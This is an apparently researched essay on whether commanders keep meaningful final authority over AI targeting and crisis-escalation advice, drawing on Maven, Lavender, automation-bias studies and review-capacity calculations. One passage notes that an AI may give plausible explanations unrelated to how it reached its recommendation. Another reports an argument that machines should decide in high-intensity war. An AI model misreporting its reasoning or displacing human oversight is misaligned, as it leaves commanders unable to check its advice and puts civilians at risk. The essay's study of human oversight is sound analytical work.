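# Whether military commanders can keep meaningful final authority over AI advice in targeting and escalation

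## What final authority over AI advice means in a strike and in a crisis

Armed forces increasingly plan operations with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The US military's main such platform is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. Under declared policy, the commander keeps final authority, the formal power to approve, change or refuse a strike or, in a confrontation between states, a step that would escalate it. Officials, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much control that power gives the commander when software has done most of the preparatory work.

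Some officials see little difficulty in keeping final authority with commanders. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US intelligence agency that ran Maven, described it as a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Anna Nadibaidze reports this remark in her 2024 article *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* and responds that having a human present does not guarantee much human judgement. The disagreement is partly factual, about how often people approve what a screen shows them with little scrutiny, and partly conceptual, about what must be true of a decision for it to count as the commander's own.

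### The targeting cycle

A strike comes at the end of a long process that militaries call the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide this cycle differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines' versions into four phases, which in practice overlap and feed back into one another.

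The cycle begins with commanders setting goals. They decide what the campaign is for, which kinds of target serve that purpose and what limits apply. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for this phase is still mostly an aspiration, although wargames that use AI may shape the goals indirectly.

Most of the software is used in the next phase, when staff identify targets and choose the means of attack. A vision algorithm detects a vehicle in drone footage. Other software combines that detection with radar, intercepted signals and phone records into one picture. The system may then nominate the vehicle or its driver as a target, for instance because the driver's movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion, and rank the nomination against others. It can also match a weapon to the target. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot for this, reportedly trained on military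 doctrine and the law of war, and a similar language model could also draft the legal reasoning for a target file. The commander still has to decide whether the object is a lawful military target, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and whether the strike is worth making. But the ranking has already affected which nominations staff examine closely and which they never open.

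During the mission, software tracks the target, alerts staff when a chosen person reaches a given place, and shows which weapons are available. The commander gives the order to strike, or withholds it if the scene has changed. Afterwards, algorithms can compare images to estimate the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

An autonomous weapon system covers much less of this cycle. It operates only during the mission. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, by matching objects to a general description that people wrote earlier. If it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts. Some equipment can work either way. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which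 the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon or as decision support depends partly on its configuration and the orders in force.

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, and that person may have little time to do so. With a human off the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, so the phrase does little to establish whether that person's authority is meaningful. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that such a person can turn out "ornamental rather than meaningful", because the arrangement does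 not account for human skills and frailties, or for how working with a machine changes behaviour.

### A decision in a crisis

Leaders have the least time to decide in a crisis when they suspect a nuclear attack. In the United States, the process is roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars later detect the missiles in flight, providing an independent check. Officers at a warning centre assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Senior commanders then brief the president, who chooses from options that planners prepared long before or decides not to respond. Any launch order goes to the crews with a code that proves its origin. The president needs nobody else's consent to give that order.

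A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. In that time, the military has to detect and assess the launch, brief the president and transmit the order. By common estimates, this leaves the president around ten minutes to decide, sometimes less.

Other crises allow far more time. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after learning of Soviet missile sites there. Advisers in such a crisis have time to argue about options such as an alert, a blockade or a limited strike, which fall short of nuclear use but can lead towards it.

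Bode divides decision support into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses, and AI could serve each of them in a crisis. Descriptive software would merge the warning data, predictive software would estimate what the adversary is about to do, and prescriptive software would recommend a response. The predictive use has no close equivalent in an ordinary strike on a vehicle. An officer who doubts that a vehicle is a missile launcher can sometimes send a second drone to check. But no sensor shows a rival government's intentions, and a leader may find out whether the forecast was right only after acting on it, or never.

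### Meaningful human control

Authority that is more than formal is usually called "meaningful human control", a term that came out of a British argument about autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". The ministry's own 2011 doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as legal under certain conditions. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group on weapons law, compared the two statements. Someone sets some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing.

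The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Those who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its consequences. According to the paper, control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for "timely consideration" of target, context and effects.

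In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* of November 2013, Article 36 asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control stops being meaningful. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) answered in part that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. The group was writing about autonomous weapons, but pressing a button on a computer's instruction describes a badly run decision-support system at least as well. The phrase "meaningful human control" also lost precision as it spread. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether humans were to control each attack, the weapon, or only its critical functions.

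Two philosophers in Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), offered a fuller theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

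They call the first condition tracking. It requires the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the system would report children at the target if, and only if, children were there. It must be right in the actual case and must also have been right if the facts had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It scored well, but would still have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A target-nomination system would fail in the same way if it picked out fighters by a travel pattern that couriers share.

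The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system and who properly understood both the system and the moral stakes. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do. If the system has a flaw he could not have known about, responsibility shifts to people involved earlier, possibly the designers.

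Whether commanders keep authority over a targeting system is a narrower question than whether humans control it in the Delft sense. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of programmers, legislators or policy-makers, and an outcome may trace back to any of them. Humans could therefore control the system in this sense while the officer who approves the strikes contributes almost nothing.

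The American wording is slightly older. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the US directive on weapon autonomy, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase. Article 36 ties control to each attack, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level for every context. The primer says that judgement means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, not manual control. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision did not clear up the ambiguity when it could have. A more basic gap for AI advice is that the directive covers only weapon systems, so it would seem to exclude software that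 only makes recommendations.

### Influence before the moment of approval

All of these formulas focus on the moment when somebody gives approval. An article in E-International Relations (2022) objects that decisions are "process outputs", so changing part of the process changes the decision, whoever gives final approval. The article's military example is the decision point, a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander to make a key choice. Staff list the courses of action beforehand in a matrix, along with the events that should trigger each one. If software monitoring the battle reports that the criteria for a certain course have been met, it has influenced both when the commander decides and what the decision seems to be about. The same applies to a president who chooses from a prepared menu of nuclear options. Staff planners have always shaped leaders' choices, but AI adds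 a contributor whose workings the rest of the staff may be unable to question.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, and that they can have none when they use a decision-support system that only gives advice.

Wood defends the weapon by arguing that people can control it before launch, when they limit its range and payload, choose the time and place, and set the sensor readings it must obtain before it attacks. For example, a competent user of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it out at night when farmers are at home. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where humans write the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon executes them, and says that control belongs in the policy loop. Mistakes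 remain possible, as they do when a soldier throws a grenade into a building, but that risk does not show that the soldier lacks control of the grenade. Wood argues that requiring direct control over every individual attack would in effect ban such weapons, along with anti-missile defences to which hardly anyone objects.

He also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat obeys its owner without grasping the owner's reasons, and no law requires a weapon to grasp reasons either. His test is whether a machine extends its user's will. He thinks decision support often does the opposite, because its users see the machine's answer before they deliberate, and that answer then frames their thinking. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, has to think through the whole engagement first. Someone who simply defers to a decision-support system has "offloaded" their will, even though every strike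 formally requires their approval.

Wood's point about sequence is his most valuable, and it fits the view of decisions as outputs. His criticisms of others are less convincing. Article 36 had accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but argued that setting parameters is not *sufficient* for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together, so a thermostat with a thoughtful owner might well satisfy it. Wood's central comparison is also uneven, because he assumes a competent and careful user for the weapon but worries about a deferential user for the advice. An officer could carelessly launch an autonomous weapon on default settings, or carefully study the raw imagery before opening the recommendation. Wood concedes that design and training make a large difference to decision support, which makes much of his claim an empirical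 one about how officers behave.

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found the older term too political, and thinks the new phrase expresses the same underlying idea.

### Four tests

Whatever the label, these accounts overlap enough to yield four tests of whether a commander's final authority is real.

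- Adequate information. The commander can see why the system recommends this target or this step, what it may have missed, and what the likely effects are. This comes from Article 36's first requirement and from tracking.
- Adequate time. There is long enough to examine the recommendation and to change one's mind about it. Article 36 wrote of timely consideration without putting a figure on it, and Nadibaidze asks for "time and space to deliberate".
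- Real power to refuse. The commander can say no, has some other course to take, and does not pay for refusal with a career. A positive action to start an attack means little if inaction is not a practical option.
- Traceable responsibility. Afterwards it is possible to name a person who understood enough, and had enough influence, to answer fairly for the result. A signature on a form does not establish that.

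Wood's argument affects where the tests apply. An officer who approves forty nominations in a shift may have too little time to pass the time test on each one, while the officer who wrote the nomination criteria had weeks. In that case, the officer who wrote the criteria, rather than the one who approved the nominations, could have control, but only if they knew how the system would behave in the field.

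A commander can also meet some of these tests and fail others. A targeting officer may have good imagery and an hour to study it, but little power to refuse if superiors expect a certain number of targets a day. A president facing a missile warning can refuse without being overruled, and nobody will doubt who was responsible, but the president may have ten minutes to judge the situation, with all the information coming from the warning system and the people who run it.

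## The view that training and testing can keep commanders in charge

Many defence officials, and some of the researchers who advise them, think that a commander who uses AI advice can pass these tests, at least when choosing targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command ran the American campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools can cut work that takes hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with his remark.

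Cooper's assurance covers only who holds final authority. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and researchers at CSET, including Lauren Kahn, argue that this authority can be meaningful. They say that commanders set the rules under which the software works, that faster analysis can leave more time for judgement, and that over-reliance comes from faults in training and procedure that armed forces can correct.

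### Rules that commanders set in advance

A commander has a good deal of control before a decision-support system recommends anything. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* advises commanders to set when, where and in what context staff may use such software, and to prepare units to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Suppose a vision algorithm estimates how likely each vehicle is to be a missile launcher. The commander can order staff to ignore estimates below 90 per cent, confirm each detection with a second kind of sensor, and leave the software off in a city where nobody has tested it.

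This is roughly Wood's "policy loop", applied to advice instead of weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) takes a similar view of Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected fighters in Gaza. In the paper's view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, those commanders are responsible, but this does not show that the levels were defensible.

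A confidence threshold is useful only if the scores are reliable. If the commander sets it at 90 per cent, about nine in ten of the vehicles with that score ought to be launchers, and only testing can show whether they are. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers sometimes report wrong answers with high confidence. CSET recommends mostly procedural remedies: operators involved in lethal operations should pass examinations, units should recertify regularly, and each unit should have an officer who records AI failures as the services already record accidents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems have escaped much policy scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that they preserve human control.

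### Where the saved time goes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's best example of software helping judgement is air strike planning. American doctrine gives staff 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the day of the mission to nominate and rank targets, match them to weapons, aircraft and crews, and write the orders. Staff have done much of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters hold different copies. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single current list would prevent that error without taking any judgement away from anyone.

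Scheduling aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours, and the two authors also expect software to cut this to a few hours, including human review. They would leave the choice of weapons to experienced planners. In a related proposal for ammunition supply, they note that staff could use the time saved to react faster or to review plans for longer and consider alternatives.

The software does not determine which of these happens. If staff can prepare ten times as many targets a day and the commander wants to strike them all, a reviewer has a tenth of the time for each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that leaders impressed by a fast system may underestimate how many people and how much time the hard judgements still require. They also expect some officers to stop double-checking information because they assume the system has already done so.

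### The 18th Airborne Corps study

The figure that supporters cite most often comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War (the Defense Department). Soldiers practise the targeting cycle, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets.

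Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the 2003 cell. Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

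The evidence comes from interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, a visit to one development exercise, and data that the corps shared from the system. Probasco studied how soldiers, officials and companies built Maven. She spends one paragraph on the comparison with 2003, gives no source for it, and does not define "performance". The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The study has no figures for how many nominations were wrong, how many nominations people rejected, or how often a reviewer caught a mistake. Firing at practice targets also could not show how many civilians a real campaign would kill. The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs, since the 20 worked in the cell while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported it.

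Later papers treat the result as firmer than this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat it several times, citing only the 2024 study. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin describe a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target accurately, whereas Probasco's hundredfold difference is in staff. Her findings suggest that a small team with Maven can process a great deal of material, but they don't show how well the team judges it. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be plenty of time to dismiss a duplicate, but it is hardly enough to decide whether to strike a house with a family in it.

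Some lesser-known details in the study are better evidence that people can stay in charge. Soldiers were sceptical of the algorithms at first, and one said they didn't work. Soldiers later noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They had engineers beside them, a 90-day cycle of changes and trials, and a separate company running continuous tests.

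These are anecdotes, and they cover only failures that somebody noticed. After an exercise, soldiers can also learn what each practice target really was, which is often impossible in war. Few users are likely to get so much help. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to Whitworth, and American forces have since used it extensively against Iran.

### Calibrated trust

An operator has calibrated trust in an algorithm when that trust matches how often the system is right in the conditions at hand, so that the operator uses it while it works and switches it off when it stops working. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An officer may approve a false detection because the system flagged it, or overlook a launcher because the system did not. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement.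 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call over-reliance "tractable" because they trace it to three causes that can be changed. The first is how well users understand the system. Drivers often learn about automated features by trying them, and a Tesla can receive a major software update with written notes but no test for the driver, whereas armed forces can require a test. The second is design, since even highly trained pilots can misread what a cockpit's automation is doing. The third is the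 organisation. The US Army's practice with the Patriot missile favoured trust in the system, while the Navy's practice with AEGIS favoured trust in the crew. The paper concludes that doctrine, training and certification can create automation bias, and that changing them can reduce it.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. Cadets at the West Point military academy used AI advice more sensibly than comparable civilians, though the researchers could not show that training was the reason. Governments have also adopted the premise that training helps. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

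Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They infer that the problem lies mainly in human factors and training. They may be right, but the finding also means that improving the software can make its users less watchful, so training has to improve just to keep them as watchful as before. For instance, a unit could plant known errors in its exercises so that operators keep expecting them.

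### When a human veto improves results

A reviewer can make results better or worse. Suppose a system nominates 100 objects for attack, of which 90 are lawful military targets and 10 are civilian. A reviewer who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions. One who catches 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 lawful targets makes 91. One who catches the same 6 but wrongly rejects 10 lawful targets makes 86, fewer than if the unit had no reviewer.

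For the general condition, let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct calls that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The veto raises the number of correct calls when

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *w* × *a*

With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong call as a right one. The first reviewer manages almost eleven times (60 per cent against 5.6), the second only about five (60 against 11.1). If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors can afford to overturn only about 0.6 per cent of the correct calls. By this measure, the better the software, the harder it is for a person to add anything. (The formula assumes that overturning a wrong call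 makes it right, which holds for a choice between striking and not striking.)

But this measure counts killing civilians and letting a launcher escape as equally bad. Let a wrongful strike count for *k* times as much as a missed target. The veto then reduces total harm when

*k* × *c* × (1 − *a*) > *w* × *a*

The second reviewer prevents 6 wrongful strikes but misses 10 targets, so that reviewer is worth having if *k* is above about 1.7. The table adds a very cautious reviewer, who catches 9 of the 10 errors but rejects 30 good nominations, and a commander who refuses every nomination. It measures harm in units of one missed target.

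| Review of 100 nominations | Correct calls | Wrongful strikes | Missed targets | Harm if *k* = 1 | Harm if *k* = 5 | Harm if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Catch 6, wrongly reject 5 | 91 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 45 |
| Catch 6, wrongly reject 10 | 86 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 50 |
| Catch 9, wrongly reject 30 | 69 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 35 | 40 |
| Refuse everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

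When *k* is 10, the best reviewer in the table is the one who is right only 69 times, and even refusing every nomination does less harm than approving them all. A reviewer should refuse a nomination when the chance that the object is civilian exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is a half if *k* is 1, about 17 per cent if *k* is 5, and about 9 per cent if *k* is 10. Since one nomination in ten is wrong here, a reviewer for whom *k* is 10 should refuse anything they cannot positively confirm.

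The result reverses when the system advises holding fire. If the system is right in 90 of 100 such cases, and a reviewer overrules it correctly 6 times and wrongly 5 times, correct calls again rise to 91. But the five wrong overrides are now attacks on civilians, so with *k* at 5, harm rises from 10 to 29. Concern for civilians therefore supports a broad power to stop a strike that the software recommends, and a much narrower power to order a strike that it advises against, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

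The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and gives no formula for weighing their lives against missed targets, so *k* is a simplification. Still, a commander who picks a confidence threshold has in effect picked a value for *k*, knowingly or not. This supports the optimists, because performance data cannot determine how much a civilian life should count, so somebody in authority has to decide. The other quantities are factual, and an exercise could measure them by mixing a known number of civilian objects into the nominations and recording what reviewers approve. The published account of the 18th Airborne Corps has no such figures.

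### Time and information that training cannot supply

Critics can reply that training doesn't give commanders more time or supply missing facts. If the first reviewer has to hurry, and catches 2 errors instead of 6 while still rejecting 5 good nominations, correct calls fall to 87. With *k* at 5, harm is 45, compared with 25 when the same person doesn't have to hurry and 50 with no review. Hurrying would therefore remove most of the benefit of review, even though a person still approves every strike.

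Optimists such as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, especially when people are under stress. They also accept that time limits and workload can worsen automation bias, but leave both outside the scope of their paper. That is a large omission, because the software's main attraction is speed. In *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a War Room podcast from the US Army War College, two of the college's faculty draw on many wargames to warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

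Commanders control much of the time available for review, which is the best answer to the concern that there is too little. In a planned air campaign, they can limit how many nominated targets each reviewer handles, require a longer look at any building where people may live, and strike fewer targets. These measures can help, but they give up some of the speed for which armies adopted the software, and a commander under pressure for results may not take them. They also fail when the enemy sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile.

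Missing information is harder to deal with. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and direct observations. It says that uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do is irreducible, and that combat data are scarce. At most, training can teach an officer to distrust a confident forecast of an adversary's next move.

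Testing has a related limit. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses that older systems such as Patriot and AEGIS follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a given output. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and their behaviour is not reliably predictable in conditions unlike those examples. Lessons about procedure from Patriot and AEGIS may carry over, but a machine-learning system's good test result in one theatre is weaker evidence of how it will perform in the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to work in a desert. They add that operators generally have no tool to warn them when such a system's output is likely to be wrong. Recertification helps when a unit knows that conditions have changed,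 but an enemy who uses decoys will try to change them without the unit noticing.

In most planned strikes, a commander who lacks time or a crucial fact can refuse or postpone, and when *k* is high that is often the right choice. A leader judging a missile warning may find waiting as dangerous as acting. There is also no record of past nuclear attacks from which to estimate how often the system, or the leader, would be right.

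## The view that approval becomes a formality

Some critics doubt that any amount of training will keep the commander's decision meaningful once software sets the pace of work. They expect officers to keep approving strikes while contributing less and less to choosing the targets. One group of these critics, made up of lawyers and political scientists, concludes that armed forces should limit the speed and scale of targeting. Two others, professors at the US Army War College, conclude that machines should make the decisions themselves in high-intensity war.

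### More nominations than reviewers can check

If a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, it has 4,800 minutes of review time a day. If the software nominates 600 targets a day, the reviewers have 8 minutes for each, and if its output doubles to 1,200, they have 4. A proper check might take 20 minutes, because someone has to look at earlier imagery, find out who lives in the building and estimate who else would die. At that rate, the team can check 240 targets a day. Properly checking all 1,200 would take 50 reviewers.

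The headquarters can hold back the nominations it has no time to check, rush the review of all of them, or check what it can and approve the rest without review. The table compares these policies using the error rates from the earlier veto example: one nomination in ten is wrong, an unhurried reviewer catches six errors in ten, and a hurried one catches two in ten.

| Policy | Wrongful strikes a day at 600 nominations | Wrongful strikes a day at 1,200 nominations |
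|---|---|---|
| Check 240 properly, hold the rest | 10 | 10 |
| Hurry through all of them | 48 | 96 |
| Check 240 properly, approve the rest unseen | 46 | 106 |

With 600 nominations, rushing the review of all of them misses slightly more errors than leaving 360 unchecked. The figure of 96 is optimistic, since it assumes that reviewers catch as much in 4 minutes as in 8. Holding back the nominations that reviewers don't have time to check properly keeps the number of wrongful strikes low, but then the headquarters gains nothing when the software finds more targets.

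In practice, some nominations need much less than 20 minutes. If 600 arrive and a reviewer can dismiss half of them in a minute each because they are duplicates or out of date, the team can properly check 225 of the remaining 300. If 1,200 arrive and half can be dismissed the same way, the team can properly check only 210 of the remaining 600. Sorting therefore helps much more at the lower volume.

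### What the reviewer sees

More time would not help a reviewer who never sees the relevant facts. A civilian loses legal protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so an officer has to know what that person is doing and in what circumstances. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a 2026 article on international law, Villar distinguishes software that displays information from software that turns it into target profiles. A profile might combine phone signals and movements that resemble those of known fighters. The officer receives the conclusion without the circumstances that gave the data meaning, and Villar calls approval in that case only "nominal input".

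She goes too far in suggesting that a profile always prevents a real assessment. An interface can link each profile to the underlying imagery, and a reviewer with enough time can ask for more. But the reviewer still sees the profile first, which was Wood's worry, and psychologists have long found that people's estimates stay close to a number or suggestion they have already seen. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that people tend to build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A reviewer can easily see a list of targets but may need hours to find the innocent explanation for someone's movements. Officers also have a career reason to accept the system's advice, because one who wrongly overrules it takes the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the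 software.

Sometimes nobody can inspect an AI's reasoning in the time available. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that the more original an AI's plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand immediately. Their main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. Asking the system for an explanation may not help, because it can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. In war, a baffling recommendation could be brilliant or the result of a software fault, and a commander may have no way to tell which before acting on it.

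### Lost practice and earlier choices

Officers may also lose the ability to judge, which Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, call "moral deskilling". Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, and neither opposes military AI. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, much as they become brave by doing brave things. An officer who mostly accepts recommendations gets little practice in deliberating, even if every recommendation is correct. Ringquist and Thompson do not measure this effect. If they are right, it might not show for years, because today's senior reviewers trained before the software arrived.

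Commanders can also take a choice away from the reviewer by turning it into a threshold. Some militaries require more senior approval for a strike when the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds a set cut-off. If software estimates the deaths and compares them with the cut-off, a nomination below it reaches the officer already marked as within limits. The officer may then check the number without asking whether this target is worth those lives. A strike expected to kill four bystanders would get the same mark whether the target was a senior commander or a driver. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that the law requires here, and may make civilian harm seem normal.

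Optimists can answer that a commander chose the threshold, and that commanders should exercise control at that stage. That works for questions a commander can settle in advance, such as which sensors must agree before staff nominate a vehicle. It works less well for proportionality, because the law requires comparing the harm expected from each attack with the advantage expected from it.

### From bottleneck to improvisation

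War College professors Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras describe how these pressures build on one another in the second essay of a three-part series that the college's online journal published in September 2024. According to Hill and Gerras (2024), sensors, masses of uncrewed weapons and dense networks will multiply decisions and make them more complex, while the people in charge lose control over how quickly they must decide. Decisions then queue up, and each delay makes the next decision worse because the information behind it is older. Asking for help achieves little when every section has a backlog, and military culture discourages giving up, so people improvise.

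Reviewers may bundle decisions. Those in the example above could group 600 nominations into 60 lists of ten and spend 20 minutes on each list. This would take only 1,200 of their 4,800 minutes, and the log would show a 20-minute check for every approved target, although each had received two minutes. Hill and Gerras say that such an arrangement has in effect become human on the loop, even if the headquarters still calls it human in the loop.

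Reviewers may also defer to the system and skip the prescribed checks. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender nominated. At that rate, ten reviewers working eight hours a day could approve 14,400 targets daily.

Officers may also change the settings without permission. An officer might lower the priority of a class of decisions, extend the time allowed for a response, replace detailed displays with summaries, or let the system handle more cases by itself. Any of these changes can shorten the queue now but cause trouble elsewhere later. For example, a unit counting on a quick answer may find that someone has downgraded its request to routine. Hill and Gerras borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that small errors spread quickly in systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

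Hill and Gerras's evidence for the sequence is thin. Besides the testimony about Lavender, they rely on an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt start hiding them in their mouths and clothes. The scene does illustrate a risk that the capacity figures don't measure. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster, and a general who sees an empty queue may likewise conclude that the reviewers can handle more. But they barely consider a commander who openly orders staff to hold back what they cannot check, which is roughly what the other camp wants.

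### The case for limiting speed and scale

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. They therefore challenge the belief that these systems are harmless because they only assist. Attackers have a duty to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander might say that little was feasible in 20 seconds, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

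Ingvild Bode's research group at the University of Southern Denmark reaches a similar view by studying how people and machines interact. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) is the group's survey of the field. Bode warns about an "ornamental" human, and Nadibaidze demands time to deliberate. Both positions imply that an army should operate only as fast as its people can exercise judgement.

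Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time that is inherent in the situation from one that superiors create. They interpret press reports as showing that, in Gaza, superiors pressed reviewers to keep up with the machine and judged them by their output. An army can end that kind of shortage by changing its orders, but it can't do so when the shortage comes from a missile already in flight.

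The three make a different argument about missile warning. Checking a system's output could use up the extra decision time that supporters hope faster analysis will give leaders. Officers would have to check it because even a system that is almost always right can raise a false alarm, and with nuclear weapons one may be too many. If software cuts the assessment from five minutes to one, and confirming the result takes four, leaders gain no time. Checking takes longer if the system is opaque.

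This calculation assumes that checking the software's output is extra work. Warning centres already compare satellite data with radar, and if the output went through the same comparison, checking it might add little work. The argument is strongest against a system that replaces an existing check, or one whose alarms nobody can trace to a particular sensor.

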